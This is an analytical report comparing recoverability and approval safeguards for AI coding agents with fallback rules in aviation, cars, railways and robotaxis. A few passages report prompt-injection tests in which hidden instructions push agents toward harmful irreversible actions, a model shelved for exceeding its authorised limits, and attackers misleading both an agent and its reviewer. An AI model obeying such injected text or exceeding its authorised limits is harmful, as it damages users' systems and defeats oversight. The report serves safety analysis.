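The user asked OpenAI to bring undo back and praised Claude Code's version, mainly because it both restores files and removes mistaken instructions from the conversation. This is one customer's opinion, but it shows that competition can also push developers towards better recovery. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has an undo command that takes a snapshot at every prompt. It works only if the project is in Git and has at least one saved version.

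Codex still limits what the agent can do without approval. OpenAI says that, by default, the agent can't use the network or write outside the project. It also needs approval before taking an action that a connected tool labels as destructive. The user normally gives this approval but can hand eligible requests to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer should block destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage, but it doesn't review commands that the sandbox already allows. Codex can therefore overwrite an unsaved file in the project without a review, and it no longer takes a snapshot by default now that undo has been withdrawn.

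### Was competition the cause?

Competition may have encouraged Anthropic to change its default. The company reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, because more productive programmers may have adopted it sooner. Even so, a rival whose agent kept asking for approval would look slow. Codex already offered a mode in which the agent could edit files and run commands inside a project without asking.

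However, users who disliked the approval prompts could turn them off without leaving Claude Code. Keeping a cautious default was therefore less of a competitive risk for Anthropic than imposing a rule that nobody could switch off. The number of users who had already turned off the prompts is more direct evidence of user demand. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Martin Emde, who works on AI tools for programmers at the payroll company Gusto, says that fatigue from approving prompts had slowed his team.

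Demand and competition are hard to tell apart, because a developer that fears losing customers will try to give them what they want. Evidence that Anthropic would have kept the prompts if its users had lacked an alternative would help to separate the two, but its public documents contain no such evidence.

Better models may also have made prior approval seem less necessary. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But among Claude Code users in general, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and they didn't jump when new models came out. This suggests that growing trust or more ambitious tasks also contributed.

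Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how often instructions hidden in websites or other content could trick an agent into a harmful, irreversible action. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex reviewer switched on. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so nearly all of Claude's resistance in this test came from the models themselves.

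The best-supported explanation is that manual approval didn't work well. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and they became less attentive as the prompts accumulated. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and the systems may flag different kinds of session in each. Anthropic also sells the product it studied. Still, the evidence gives it a reason to replace manual approval that is unrelated to matching a rival.

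A faulty safeguard and limited demand both seem more likely than competition to explain why OpenAI removed undo from Codex. Codex's main rival, Claude Code, offered a similar feature, so OpenAI wasn't copying Anthropic when it dropped undo. Competition would be a more plausible explanation if the snapshots had made Codex noticeably slower or more expensive, but OpenAI hasn't published figures on this.

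### What company-wide commitments add

Competition played a clearer part when Anthropic changed its policy on developing new models. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model likewise accepts more danger when its lead is small. But the pledge concerned model development, so it is only indirect evidence about recoverability requirements for agents. A pause could also delay every product a company sells, whereas a file checkpoint may add only milliseconds to a task.

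OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that developers aren't relaxing recoverability requirements. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company abandoned a public release planned for October after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a chance to sell a newer model while its rivals continued to release theirs. But buyers may not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation with customers as well as the public. The decision is better evidence that developers will hold back a model with visible faults than that they will keep a safeguard whose absence buyers rarely notice.

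## How did aviation relax its diversion rule?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits a twin-engine airliner's diversion time, which is the flying time to a usable airport with one engine out. Every point on the route must therefore be a recoverable state, from which the aircraft can reach an airport on its remaining engine. The rule costs companies money, and the industry pressed for longer limits. The FAA raised the limit from 60 minutes in 1953 to 330 minutes for some aircraft by 2011, but it made airlines and manufacturers show that their aircraft had become more reliable.

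### From 60 minutes to 330

*Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), an FAA guidance circular for airlines, traces the rule to 1936, when an airline flying aircraft with two piston engines had to show that it could land at least every 100 miles along the route. In 1953, regulators replaced this with a limit of 60 minutes' flying time from an airport for aircraft with two or three engines. In 1964, they exempted three-engine aircraft but kept the limit for two-engine aircraft, whose engines they didn't consider reliable enough.

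The 60-minute rule let the head of the FAA approve longer routes without rewriting the regulation, because it began with the words "Unless authorized by the administrator", as quoted in Avgeekery's *The Boeing 767 and the Birth of ETOPS*. The FAA first approved such routes in 1977, for Caribbean flights up to 75 minutes from an airport, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

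Some airlines outside the United States followed a looser guideline from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Australian Aviation's *ETOPS Comes of Age* gives the ICAO limit as 90 minutes at the speed an aircraft flies with all its engines working. Aircraft fly faster on all their engines than on one, so the ICAO limit allowed more extra distance than the added minutes alone would have. From 1976, airlines flew the twin-engine Airbus A300 across the North Atlantic under this guideline.

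Boeing wanted its new twin, the 767, to cross oceans too. According to Avgeekery, Boeing's director of engineering, Dick Taylor, approached J. Lynn Helms of the FAA, who replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water. Avgeekery dates this to 1980 and calls Helms the head of the FAA, but he took that post on 22 April 1981, according to *A Historical Perspective*, so either the conversation took place later or Helms wasn't yet in charge. He left the post on 31 January 1984.

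On 1 February 1985, TWA flew a 767 from Boston to Paris under a 120-minute diversion limit. The FAA published a general procedure for approving such flights that June. The programme became known as ETOPS, which originally referred to extended-range flights by twin-engine aircraft and now stands for "extended operations". The FAA raised the limit to 180 minutes in December 1988. In 2000, it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when the usual diversion airports were unavailable.

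Until 2007, the FAA ran the programme through exceptions and advisory documents. It then wrote it into regulation and allowed longer diversion limits, including 240 minutes in some regions and no fixed limit in certain others, where the distance allowed depends on the aircraft's own systems. It approved the Boeing 777 for 330 minutes in December 2011. Air New Zealand first used that limit in December 2015, between Auckland and Buenos Aires.

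### What a longer limit was worth

Under the 60-minute rule, twin-engine aircraft crossing the Atlantic had to take indirect routes to stay near airports, as Air & Space Magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* describes. Aircraft with three or four engines could avoid the detour but burned more fuel. On the Boston–Paris route, a twin-engine 767 burned about 7,000 lb less fuel per hour than a three-engine Lockheed L-1011. TWA spent $2.6 million on each of its 767s to meet the 120-minute standard.

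If fuel cost 80 cents a gallon, burning 7,000 lb less an hour would save TWA about $840 an hour. The airline would recover its $2.6 million investment after roughly 3,100 flying hours, or about ten months at ten hours a day. The saving per passenger was smaller than these figures suggest, because the L-1011 was a larger aircraft.

The 180-minute limit opened new routes as well as shortening old ones. According to a newspaper report of 30 December 1988 in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, the change would let 767s fly from the US West Coast to Hawaii for the first time. Airlines and manufacturers welcomed the change, which was valuable enough for them to pay for the safety measures the FAA attached to it.

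### What the FAA demanded in return

The FAA approved the aircraft and the airline separately. The aircraft needed at least three independent electrical generators. If its design relied on an auxiliary power unit, that unit had to be able to start after hours in the cold at high altitude. The cargo hold's fire suppression system had to last 15 minutes longer than the longest permitted diversion. The FAA also normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of service so it could see how often the engines shut down in flight and why.

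An airline needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport. It then needed a year at 120 minutes before it could move to 180, although the FAA could accept other evidence of competence. Each flight had to carry enough fuel for a diversion, and the airline had to check that the weather at the diversion airports would permit a landing.

When the FAA first relaxed the rule in 1985, it approved aircraft without a numerical standard for engine reliability, as it acknowledges in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule. It examined each cause of engine trouble and required a repair or a change of procedure. The numerical standard came with the 180-minute limit, so the first relaxation relied more on engineers' judgement than the later ones did. The FAA came to require an engine shutdown rate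 no higher than about 1 per 20,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes, 1 per 50,000 for 180 minutes, and 1 per 100,000 for most longer limits.

The FAA tracks the worldwide engine shutdown rate for each combination of aircraft and engine over the previous 12 months. If the rate rises above the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will reduce it, and it can withdraw the approval. As of August 2026, airlines still had to monitor engine reliability after approval, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces US regulations.

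The FAA doesn't withdraw an airline's approval because of its shutdown rate alone, since one event can distort the rate for a small fleet. Ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown puts the airline above 1 per 100,000 engine-hours. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below that rate. The FAA investigates further if shutdowns continue, and it can shorten the airline's diversion limit or revoke its approval if the shutdowns have a common cause or reveal a systemic problem.

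### How the limit could grow while the risk fell

The main danger for a twin-engine aircraft is that one engine fails and the other fails before the aircraft reaches an airport. If an engine shuts down r times per hour on average, the chance that the remaining engine shuts down during a diversion of d hours is about r × d. At a rate of one shutdown per 20,000 hours, the chance during a 120-minute diversion, the longest allowed, is 2/20,000, or 1 in 10,000.

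The chance of losing both engines on a given flight is much smaller, because one must fail first. A twin accumulates 2T engine-hours on a flight of T hours, so the chance of a first failure is about 2 × T × r. Multiplying this by the chance that the second engine then fails, d × r, gives 2 × T × d × r². The table shows the result for a ten-hour flight at the maximum permitted shutdown rates.

| Diversion limit | Shutdown rate | Second engine fails during the diversion | Both engines fail on a ten-hour flight |
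|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 per 20,000 hours | 2/20,000 = 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 180 minutes | 1 per 50,000 hours | 3/50,000 = 1 in 16,667 | 1 in 42 million |
| 330 minutes | 1 per 100,000 hours | 5.5/100,000 = 1 in 18,182 | 1 in 91 million |

Although the diversion limit nearly tripled, the risk of a second failure fell by 45%. The calculation overstates the danger by treating every first failure as if it happened at the greatest permitted distance from an airport. But it also treats engine failures as independent, which can greatly understate the danger.

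The FAA used similar reasoning in its 2003 proposal. Its risk index multiplies the length of the route, L, by the average distance to a diversion airport, D, and the square of the engine failure rate, E:

index = L × D × E²

Suppose a route is 5,500 nautical miles long, the average distance to an airport is 800 nautical miles, and engines fail 0.02 times per 1,000 hours. The index is 1,760. If the failure rate halves to 0.01, the average distance can quadruple to 3,200 nautical miles without changing the index.

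The FAA did not require more reliable engines for every extension. When it allowed diversions of up to 207 minutes, it kept the engine reliability standard for 180 minutes, so the chance of the second engine failing during a diversion of the maximum length rose by 15%, to about 1 in 14,500. European authorities wanted the standard tightened to 1 engine shutdown per 100,000 hours. The FAA refused because airlines could use the extra 27 minutes only on particular North Pacific flights, when they had no suitable airport within 180 minutes.

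The FAA's required rate also stops falling once it reaches 1 per 100,000, however long the diversion. At that rate, a six-hour diversion carries the same risk of a second failure as the 180-minute limit, and a ten-hour diversion raises the risk back to 1 in 10,000. The FAA argues that at this level of reliability, independent engine failures are so rare that other dangers matter more. It still advises airlines to stay within 180 minutes where possible, because longer diversions carry more risk. The FAA listed the circular containing this advice as active in September 2026.

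Some critics rejected the whole approach. In *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview* (1990), the safety analyst Robert Besco argues that one engine failure shouldn't force an aircraft to operate under emergency conditions. A lower failure rate makes that emergency less common, but a twin still has no spare engine after the first failure, whereas a three-engine aircraft does.

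### Europe's slower approval of the 777

The requirement for a year of service at 120 minutes was a problem for manufacturers of new aircraft. In 1990, Boeing persuaded the FAA that it could deliver the 777 ready for the 180-minute limit on its first day in service. Boeing had to show that the new design was free of the faults that had caused shutdowns in earlier aircraft, test the aircraft extensively on the ground and in the air, and maintain a system for reporting and fixing problems. The FAA's original conditions for the 777 required a demonstration test of 1,000 flight cycles, each made up of a takeoff, a flight and a landing. The agency later proposed changing that requirement in its *Special Conditions* (2003).

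The Joint Aviation Authorities, which coordinated aviation regulation in Europe, were less willing to accept tests in place of experience. They rated the 777 for only 120 minutes when it entered service there, and airlines had to fly it for a year without trouble before moving to 180 minutes. This put European airlines at a disadvantage on remote routes, but probably a modest one, since twins could fly most North Atlantic routes within the 120-minute limit.

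European regulators later became more willing to approve long limits in advance. In 2014, they approved the Airbus A350 for 370 minutes before any airline had put it into service.

### Why aircraft with more engines got new rules

While the FAA was giving twin-engine aircraft more freedom, it also extended many of the ETOPS requirements, from 2007, to passenger aircraft with three or four engines if they flew more than 180 minutes from an airport.

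Three- and four-engine aircraft need diversion airports mainly for emergencies other than engine failure. The FAA calculated that a three-engine aircraft could have 20 times the engine failure rate of a twin, and a four-engine aircraft ten times, with the same risk of losing too much thrust to keep flying. But extra engines don't help with a fire or a sick passenger. They also don't guarantee enough fuel after a loss of cabin pressure, when an aircraft has to descend to around 10,000 feet, where it burns more. Boeing studied a modern four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour flight. If it lost cabin pressure between about 7.25 and 12.5 hours into the flight, it couldn't reach either its origin or its destination.

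Operators and manufacturers of the larger aircraft replied that 35 years of experience had shown such rules to be unnecessary and too expensive. The FAA conceded some points. It dropped the proposed maintenance programme for aircraft with more than two engines, gave airlines six years to upgrade their fire suppression, and exempted freighters with three or four engines from most of the rule. According to AeroSavvy's *Significant Changes* (2015), the FAA agreed with cargo operators that the safety benefit didn't justify the cost.

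ICAO issued its own standards for these longer diversions in 2017 and included four-engine aircraft. Regulators had relaxed the diversion rule where the original danger had declined, but they had also tightened it where they found dangers that the old rule did not cover.

### The safety record

According to the FAA, airlines worldwide flew fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA had considered 1 shutdown per 50,000 hours the best the industry could achieve, but fleets reached 1 per 100,000 or better.

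The FAA gives the ETOPS design and maintenance requirements much of the credit for more reliable engines. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) likewise presents ETOPS as a case in which safety and economics improved together. Engines might have become more reliable anyway, since manufacturers had other reasons to improve them. But the prospect of longer routes gave airlines and manufacturers a direct financial reason to find and fix the causes of shutdowns.

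Boeing, which had aircraft to sell, argued that twinjets were at least as safe as larger aircraft. According to AOPA's *Turbine Pilot*, it cited lower accident rates for twinjets built since 1970 than for jets with three or four engines. These rates are limited evidence that longer diversions are safe, because they cover accidents from all causes and include many flights that never go far from an airport.

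The FAA describes two cases in which twin-engine airplanes landed without engine power. In 1983, an Air Canada 767 took off with too little fuel and glided to a landing at Gimli, in Canada. In August 2001, an Air Transat A330 lost its fuel through a leak and glided to the Azores. The FAA attributes both safe landings largely to luck. Both airplanes had run out of fuel, so better engines would not have helped. The FAA responded by requiring a warning while the crew still has enough fuel to divert.

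A single cause can also stop every engine on an aircraft with more than two. AVweb's *ETOPS Mania* describes a Boeing 747-400 that flew into volcanic ash near Anchorage in 1989 and lost all four engines. The crew restarted them and landed, but the aircraft suffered $80 million in damage. In another case, a maintenance mistake nearly stopped all three engines of an Eastern Airlines L-1011. ETOPS procedures therefore discourage having one person work on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft before a flight.

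The shutdown rate also depends on what the FAA counts. It counts a shutdown if a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on again, but not if the engine restarts automatically or keeps running without producing the desired thrust. Defense Daily notes that the figures also leave out engines that crews throttle back to idle. An airline can therefore have a low shutdown rate while its aircraft lose useful thrust.

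All these figures date from before the FAA approved the 330-minute limit. They are strong evidence that the 120- and 180-minute limits worked, but they can't show how safe the longest diversions are.

### Would the same approach work for agents?

A developer could try to make a similar trade. Suppose an agent makes a damaging error in one task out of 1,000 and its fallback fails 1% of the time, so one task in 100,000 ends in damage that can't be repaired. If a better agent errs in only one task out of 10,000, its fallback could fail 10% of the time without increasing the rate of irreparable damage. The developer might then let the agent work longer between checkpoints, or rely on refunds and corrections that sometimes fail.

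This works only if the developer knows the agent's error rate on the work it will actually do. At one shutdown per 50,000 hours, the FAA's 250,000 engine-hours would include about five shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate. A large developer can collect thousands of agent runs much faster than an airline can collect flights. But an engine does nearly the same job on every flight, while an agent may repair code and then negotiate a contract, and a low error rate on the first task is weak evidence of a low error rate on the second.

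The FAA also approves specific combinations of aircraft and engine, so one combination's record doesn't automatically transfer to another. The equivalent for an agent would be a particular model in a particular harness. GPT-5.4's success rate in the AgentRewind experiment depended on the harness. A developer that releases a new model every few months would have to measure reliability again each time. Tests before release could replace some of the operating experience, as they did for the 777, if developers knew which faults to look for.

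Shared causes are a bigger problem. If one engine shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the chance of losing the second engine after the first would be at least 1 in 1,000, about 17 times the table's figure for 180 minutes. Making each engine more reliable would hardly reduce that chance unless the shared causes became rarer too.

Two copies of the same model may misread an instruction in the same way, so a second copy is a less reliable backup than a second engine. An agent that retries a task after a rollback may also repeat its error, and Wang and colleagues judged that this would have happened in most of the failed runs they traced. An attacker can also write instructions that mislead both the agent and its reviewer, while engines face no comparable opponent.

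Backups are more promising as a fallback, because an agent that misunderstands something can't damage a copy stored out of its reach. If the agent has permission to delete the copy, one mistake can destroy both the records and their backup. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the records and the backup under separate control, much as airlines avoid having one mechanic service both engines.

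The FAA's approach depended on enforcement as well as good measurements. An airline couldn't extend its limit to match a rival's without the FAA's permission, whereas an AI developer can save checkpoints less often without asking anyone. The FAA could also check compliance using flight plans and shutdown reports.

The FAA worried that longer limits for twin-engine planes would give governments another excuse to let remote airports close or decay. The US military had already abandoned long-standing diversion airfields on Adak and Wake islands. Companies that seldom need to restore an agent's work might similarly stop paying for old backups or testing whether they still work. A developer that later found its agents less reliable than expected would then have to rebuild the backup system before it could require agents to use it.

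## When have other regulators held or relaxed fallback rules?

The FAA let twin-engine aircraft fly farther from an airport as their engines became more reliable. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far refused a comparable request to let one pilot fly an airliner alone during cruise. Regulators of cars and trains have compromised by raising a speed limit while keeping the fallback, or by giving companies more time to install one. The FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a fallback that failed in two fatal crashes.

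### Why Europe kept the second pilot

According to EASA, EU rules require two pilots at the controls of all commercial jets and of other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The second pilot checks the first pilot's decisions and takes over if that pilot falls ill. On some long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting.

Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other slept. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* names Airbus and Dassault as supporters and says airlines could then use two pilots on some flights that now need three or four. Fortune (2022) reported that an association of the world's planemakers also urged ICAO to plan for such flights. EASA set out the terms of a possible rule change in a document dated 20 December 2023.

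EASA also commissioned research on whether the change would be as safe as the existing rule. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on industry interviews, a large survey, earlier studies and two simulator experiments. In the procedure tested, the resting pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

Their main concern is that a sleeping pilot isn't immediately available as a fallback. Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. The test procedure barred pilots from taking part in decisions for 15 minutes after they woke, but most participants in one experiment had difficulty following it. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act for only 15 to 30 seconds, and it's unclear whether a sleeping pilot could wake up and put on an oxygen mask within 15 seconds.

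A sleeping pilot also can't notice that the other pilot has fallen ill. An earlier simulation suggested that an awake colleague notices in about 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues judged that existing sensors detect incapacitation less accurately than a colleague does, especially when it is partial. Software that checks for illogical commands may detect nothing for a long time, because a pilot gives few commands during cruise. In one simulated flight, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

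This evidence doesn't prove that flying with one pilot in cruise is more dangerous. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The researchers couldn't assess the systems that would help the lone pilot and brief the returning one, because the manufacturers hadn't supplied details. Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, and EASA reached the same conclusion for existing cockpit designs.

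The rule survived because the manufacturers had to prove the change was safe. If critics of the change had instead had to prove it was dangerous, the same evidence might have led to the opposite decision.

The financial case for the change was also weaker than the possible saving on crews suggests. Rutten and colleagues assumed that EU limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit. Airlines could save money by carrying fewer pilots only if regulators relaxed those limits too, and would also have to pay for new cockpit systems, procedures and training.

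*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that by January 2025 EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030. The agency now wants to see the benefits of new cockpit technology demonstrated with both pilots present. An AI developer could similarly run an automatic reviewer alongside human reviewers before letting it replace them.

### How the FAA withdrew an exemption

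Regulators can also reverse a relaxation. On 28 September 2026, the FAA announced that it would stop letting pilots fly certain larger Cessna Citation business jets alone. These aircraft normally require two pilots, but pilots could get permission to fly them alone through organisations that held FAA exemptions.

National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* reports that these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of other Cessna jets flown by one pilot. The FAA had to make assumptions about how many pilots were on board, and it compared different types of aircraft, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of removing the second pilot.

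The evidence that people had broken the conditions of the exemptions was more direct. The FAA found incomplete records, training on devices the exemptions didn't allow, and improper tests of pilots, including falsified records. In one category, 13 of the 14 organisations lost their exemptions or didn't get them extended. The FAA had replaced a second person in the cockpit, a fallback it could check easily, with training conditions it could check only through paperwork.

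### How cars gained speed but kept the fallback

Automated lane keeping lets a car steer, accelerate and brake by itself on a motorway, but the driver must take over when asked. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down and stops. This minimum-risk manoeuvre is intended to leave the car in an acceptable state, even if the journey is unfinished.

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems. It took effect on 22 January 2021, according to United Nations records. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, so drivers could use the system on a motorway only in slow traffic.

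By September 2021, an international working group was considering higher speeds. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists comments on the increase from associations of carmakers and parts suppliers. In January 2022, the group's British co-chair presented proposals to allow lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, according to a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

Switzerland called the increase counterproductive because it was revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan, Canada and the United States also withheld support, referring to the agreed framework for the UN's work on automation.

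The UN vehicle forum nevertheless adopted the increase to 130 km/h. The change also added provisions on lane changes, the minimum-risk manoeuvre, emergency vehicles and data collection, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). It took effect on 4 January 2023 (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*).

The higher speed makes the fallback harder to carry out. If a car brakes at a steady 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 35 metres and four seconds to stop from 60 km/h, but about 163 metres and nine seconds from 130 km/h. A car that stops in a motorway lane also endangers the drivers behind it. Moving to the hard shoulder would reduce this danger, but the car would have to change lanes safely without the driver's help. A Japanese laboratory submitted a study of such lane changes in September 2021.

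The regulation had been in force for less than eight months then, so regulators can't have had much evidence of how often approved systems failed on the road. They relied more on tests and design requirements than the FAA did for diversion times. The manoeuvre remained compulsory, but that alone doesn't show the risk stayed the same.

### Why American railroads got five more years

Positive train control is a fallback that can automatically slow or stop a train if the crew fails to. In 2008, after a commuter train crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress required it on many main lines by 31 December 2015.

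Railroads had to fit equipment to their trains and tracks and make different companies' systems work together. As the deadline approached, the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 29 railroads. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three couldn't give a date. Only five expected to have the system working on their own tracks by the deadline. The remaining railroad was exempt because of its low speeds.

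Even the five railroads that met the deadline depended on other railroads. A commuter railroad may run trains on a freight company's track, or let freight trains use its own. The system can't fully protect shared track until the other company's trains have it too. Agents that act on other companies' systems face a similar difficulty when a supplier refuses a cancellation.

The industry asked for more time, according to AJOT's *Railroads install crash prevention system ahead of U.S. deadline*. It argued that the deadline was impractical, not that trains had become safe enough to do without the crash prevention system. On 29 October 2015, the president signed a law that moved the deadline to the end of 2018. The U.S. Department of Transportation explains that the regulator had to give a railroad until the end of 2020 if it met six criteria. The extra two years were only for certain operational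 work, not for installing hardware.

The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was working on all 57,536 required route miles. It had also certified that each system met the technical requirements. Congress had therefore delayed the protection by five years without abandoning it. Passengers and crews bore the added risk during that time, while the railroads could spread their spending over a longer period.

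The case offers some support for phasing in a recoverability requirement for AI agents. If most developers couldn't yet undo the effects of shell commands, for example, a regulator could set dates for building and testing a way to do so. The dates would need to be enforceable, since a developer that expects repeated extensions has little reason to finish early.

### How sales pressure weakened a fallback on the 737 MAX

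Boeing designed a flight-control function called MCAS to make the 737 MAX feel like earlier 737s to pilots. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down, and a false reading from a single sensor could activate it. Comparing that reading with a second sensor's would have offered some protection, because a disagreement is enough reason to stop the function from acting, even if it doesn't show which reading is wrong. Without this check, the main fallback was for a pilot to recognise the problem and respond quickly.

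Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond quickly enough to a false activation. According to Fortune (2020), a House committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to one in 2012 and considered the situation potentially catastrophic. In 2016, an engineer who had watched a pilot struggle in a simulator asked about repeated activations, and another employee questioned the use of one sensor. According to CBS News, the committee found that Boeing dismissed such questions or didn't investigate them thoroughly.

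Boeing had a financial reason to avoid training that could have prepared pilots for a false activation. Under a December 2011 contract, Boeing had to discount every MAX delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. AirInsight quotes the committee's description of the contract, and CBS News puts the potential cost at up to $400 million. Boeing was also competing with Airbus's A320neo, according to Courthouse News.

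The contract shows that a buyer can also create pressure to relax a fallback. Southwest had a reason to prefer an aircraft that its existing pilots could fly with little extra training, and it negotiated a discount in case the training became more expensive. Both companies knew the size of that discount but couldn't be sure how much a crash would cost.

Boeing persuaded the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. According to the passage AirInsight quotes, Boeing made the request hours after getting approval for a redesign of the function. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 without requiring simulator training. So pilots were supposed to be the fallback for a function that many of them didn't know existed.

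Two 737 MAX crashes killed 189 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee blamed Boeing and the FAA. According to Good Morning America, an FAA risk assessment estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years without changes to MCAS.

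The FAA then required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports. In January 2020, Boeing agreed to support simulator training. Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification, and the law took effect that December.

Lawmakers suggested that Boeing wanted to save money and reach the market quickly. The contract and the competition with Airbus make this plausible, but they don't prove that each design decision had a commercial motive. Engineers can also underestimate a danger because they misjudge how pilots will behave.

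### How Waymo's fallback blocked San Francisco's streets

A fallback that protects its user can still harm other people. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to continue. In one day, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

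City officials heard of 63 cases of Waymo cars stopping in intersections. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that only about 70 employees were available at a time to assist the company's entire fleet. If all 1,000 San Francisco cars had requested help at once and each request took a minute, 70 employees would have needed more than 14 minutes to answer them all, even if no requests came from other cities.

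At 5:46 p.m., the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that a stopped car was reportedly blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to text messages described in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. Stopping may have been the safest choice for the passenger in each car, but it delayed other drivers and may have delayed help for people waiting for firefighters.

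The stopped cars also obstructed each other. A Stanford CIS analysis suggested that someone might have to move particular cars first to clear the rest, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. A company that runs hundreds of agents could have the same problem during a network failure. Each agent might stop safely and ask for approval, but together they could lock records that other agents need and send employees more approval requests than they can handle.

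Experts disagreed about whether regulators should make the human fallback more reliable or have robotaxis rely on it less. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote assistance, including backup staff for major failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and blamed regulators for requiring one.

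California regulators examined the incident, but the problem returned. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, the mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, Pho reported on proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (*Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026). These proposals would regulate how the fallback affects the public as well as passengers.

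### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on four points that could affect whether a fallback rule survives commercial pressure.

| Case | Evidence of reliability | Who could suffer losses | How regulators could check compliance | Whether rivals faced the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pilot in cruise | Simulator tests, but few details of the replacement systems | Passengers, crews and airlines | Count the pilots on duty | Yes, under EU rules |
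| Automated lane keeping | Little road experience when discussions of higher speeds began | People in the car and other drivers | Test each type of car and require data recording | Yes, where the regulation applied |
| Positive train control | Certification of each railroad's system | Passengers, crews and railroads | Count the equipped route miles and test the system | Yes, for all 41 railroads covered |
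| 737 MAX | Tests raised doubts that Boeing didn't resolve | Passengers, crews, airlines and Boeing | Review information that came largely from Boeing | Partly, because training needs differed between aircraft |
| Waymo stoppage | Thousands of successful crossings, but too little remote help | Other drivers and people needing emergency services | Test the response to a simulated emergency | Yes, for robotaxis with California permits |

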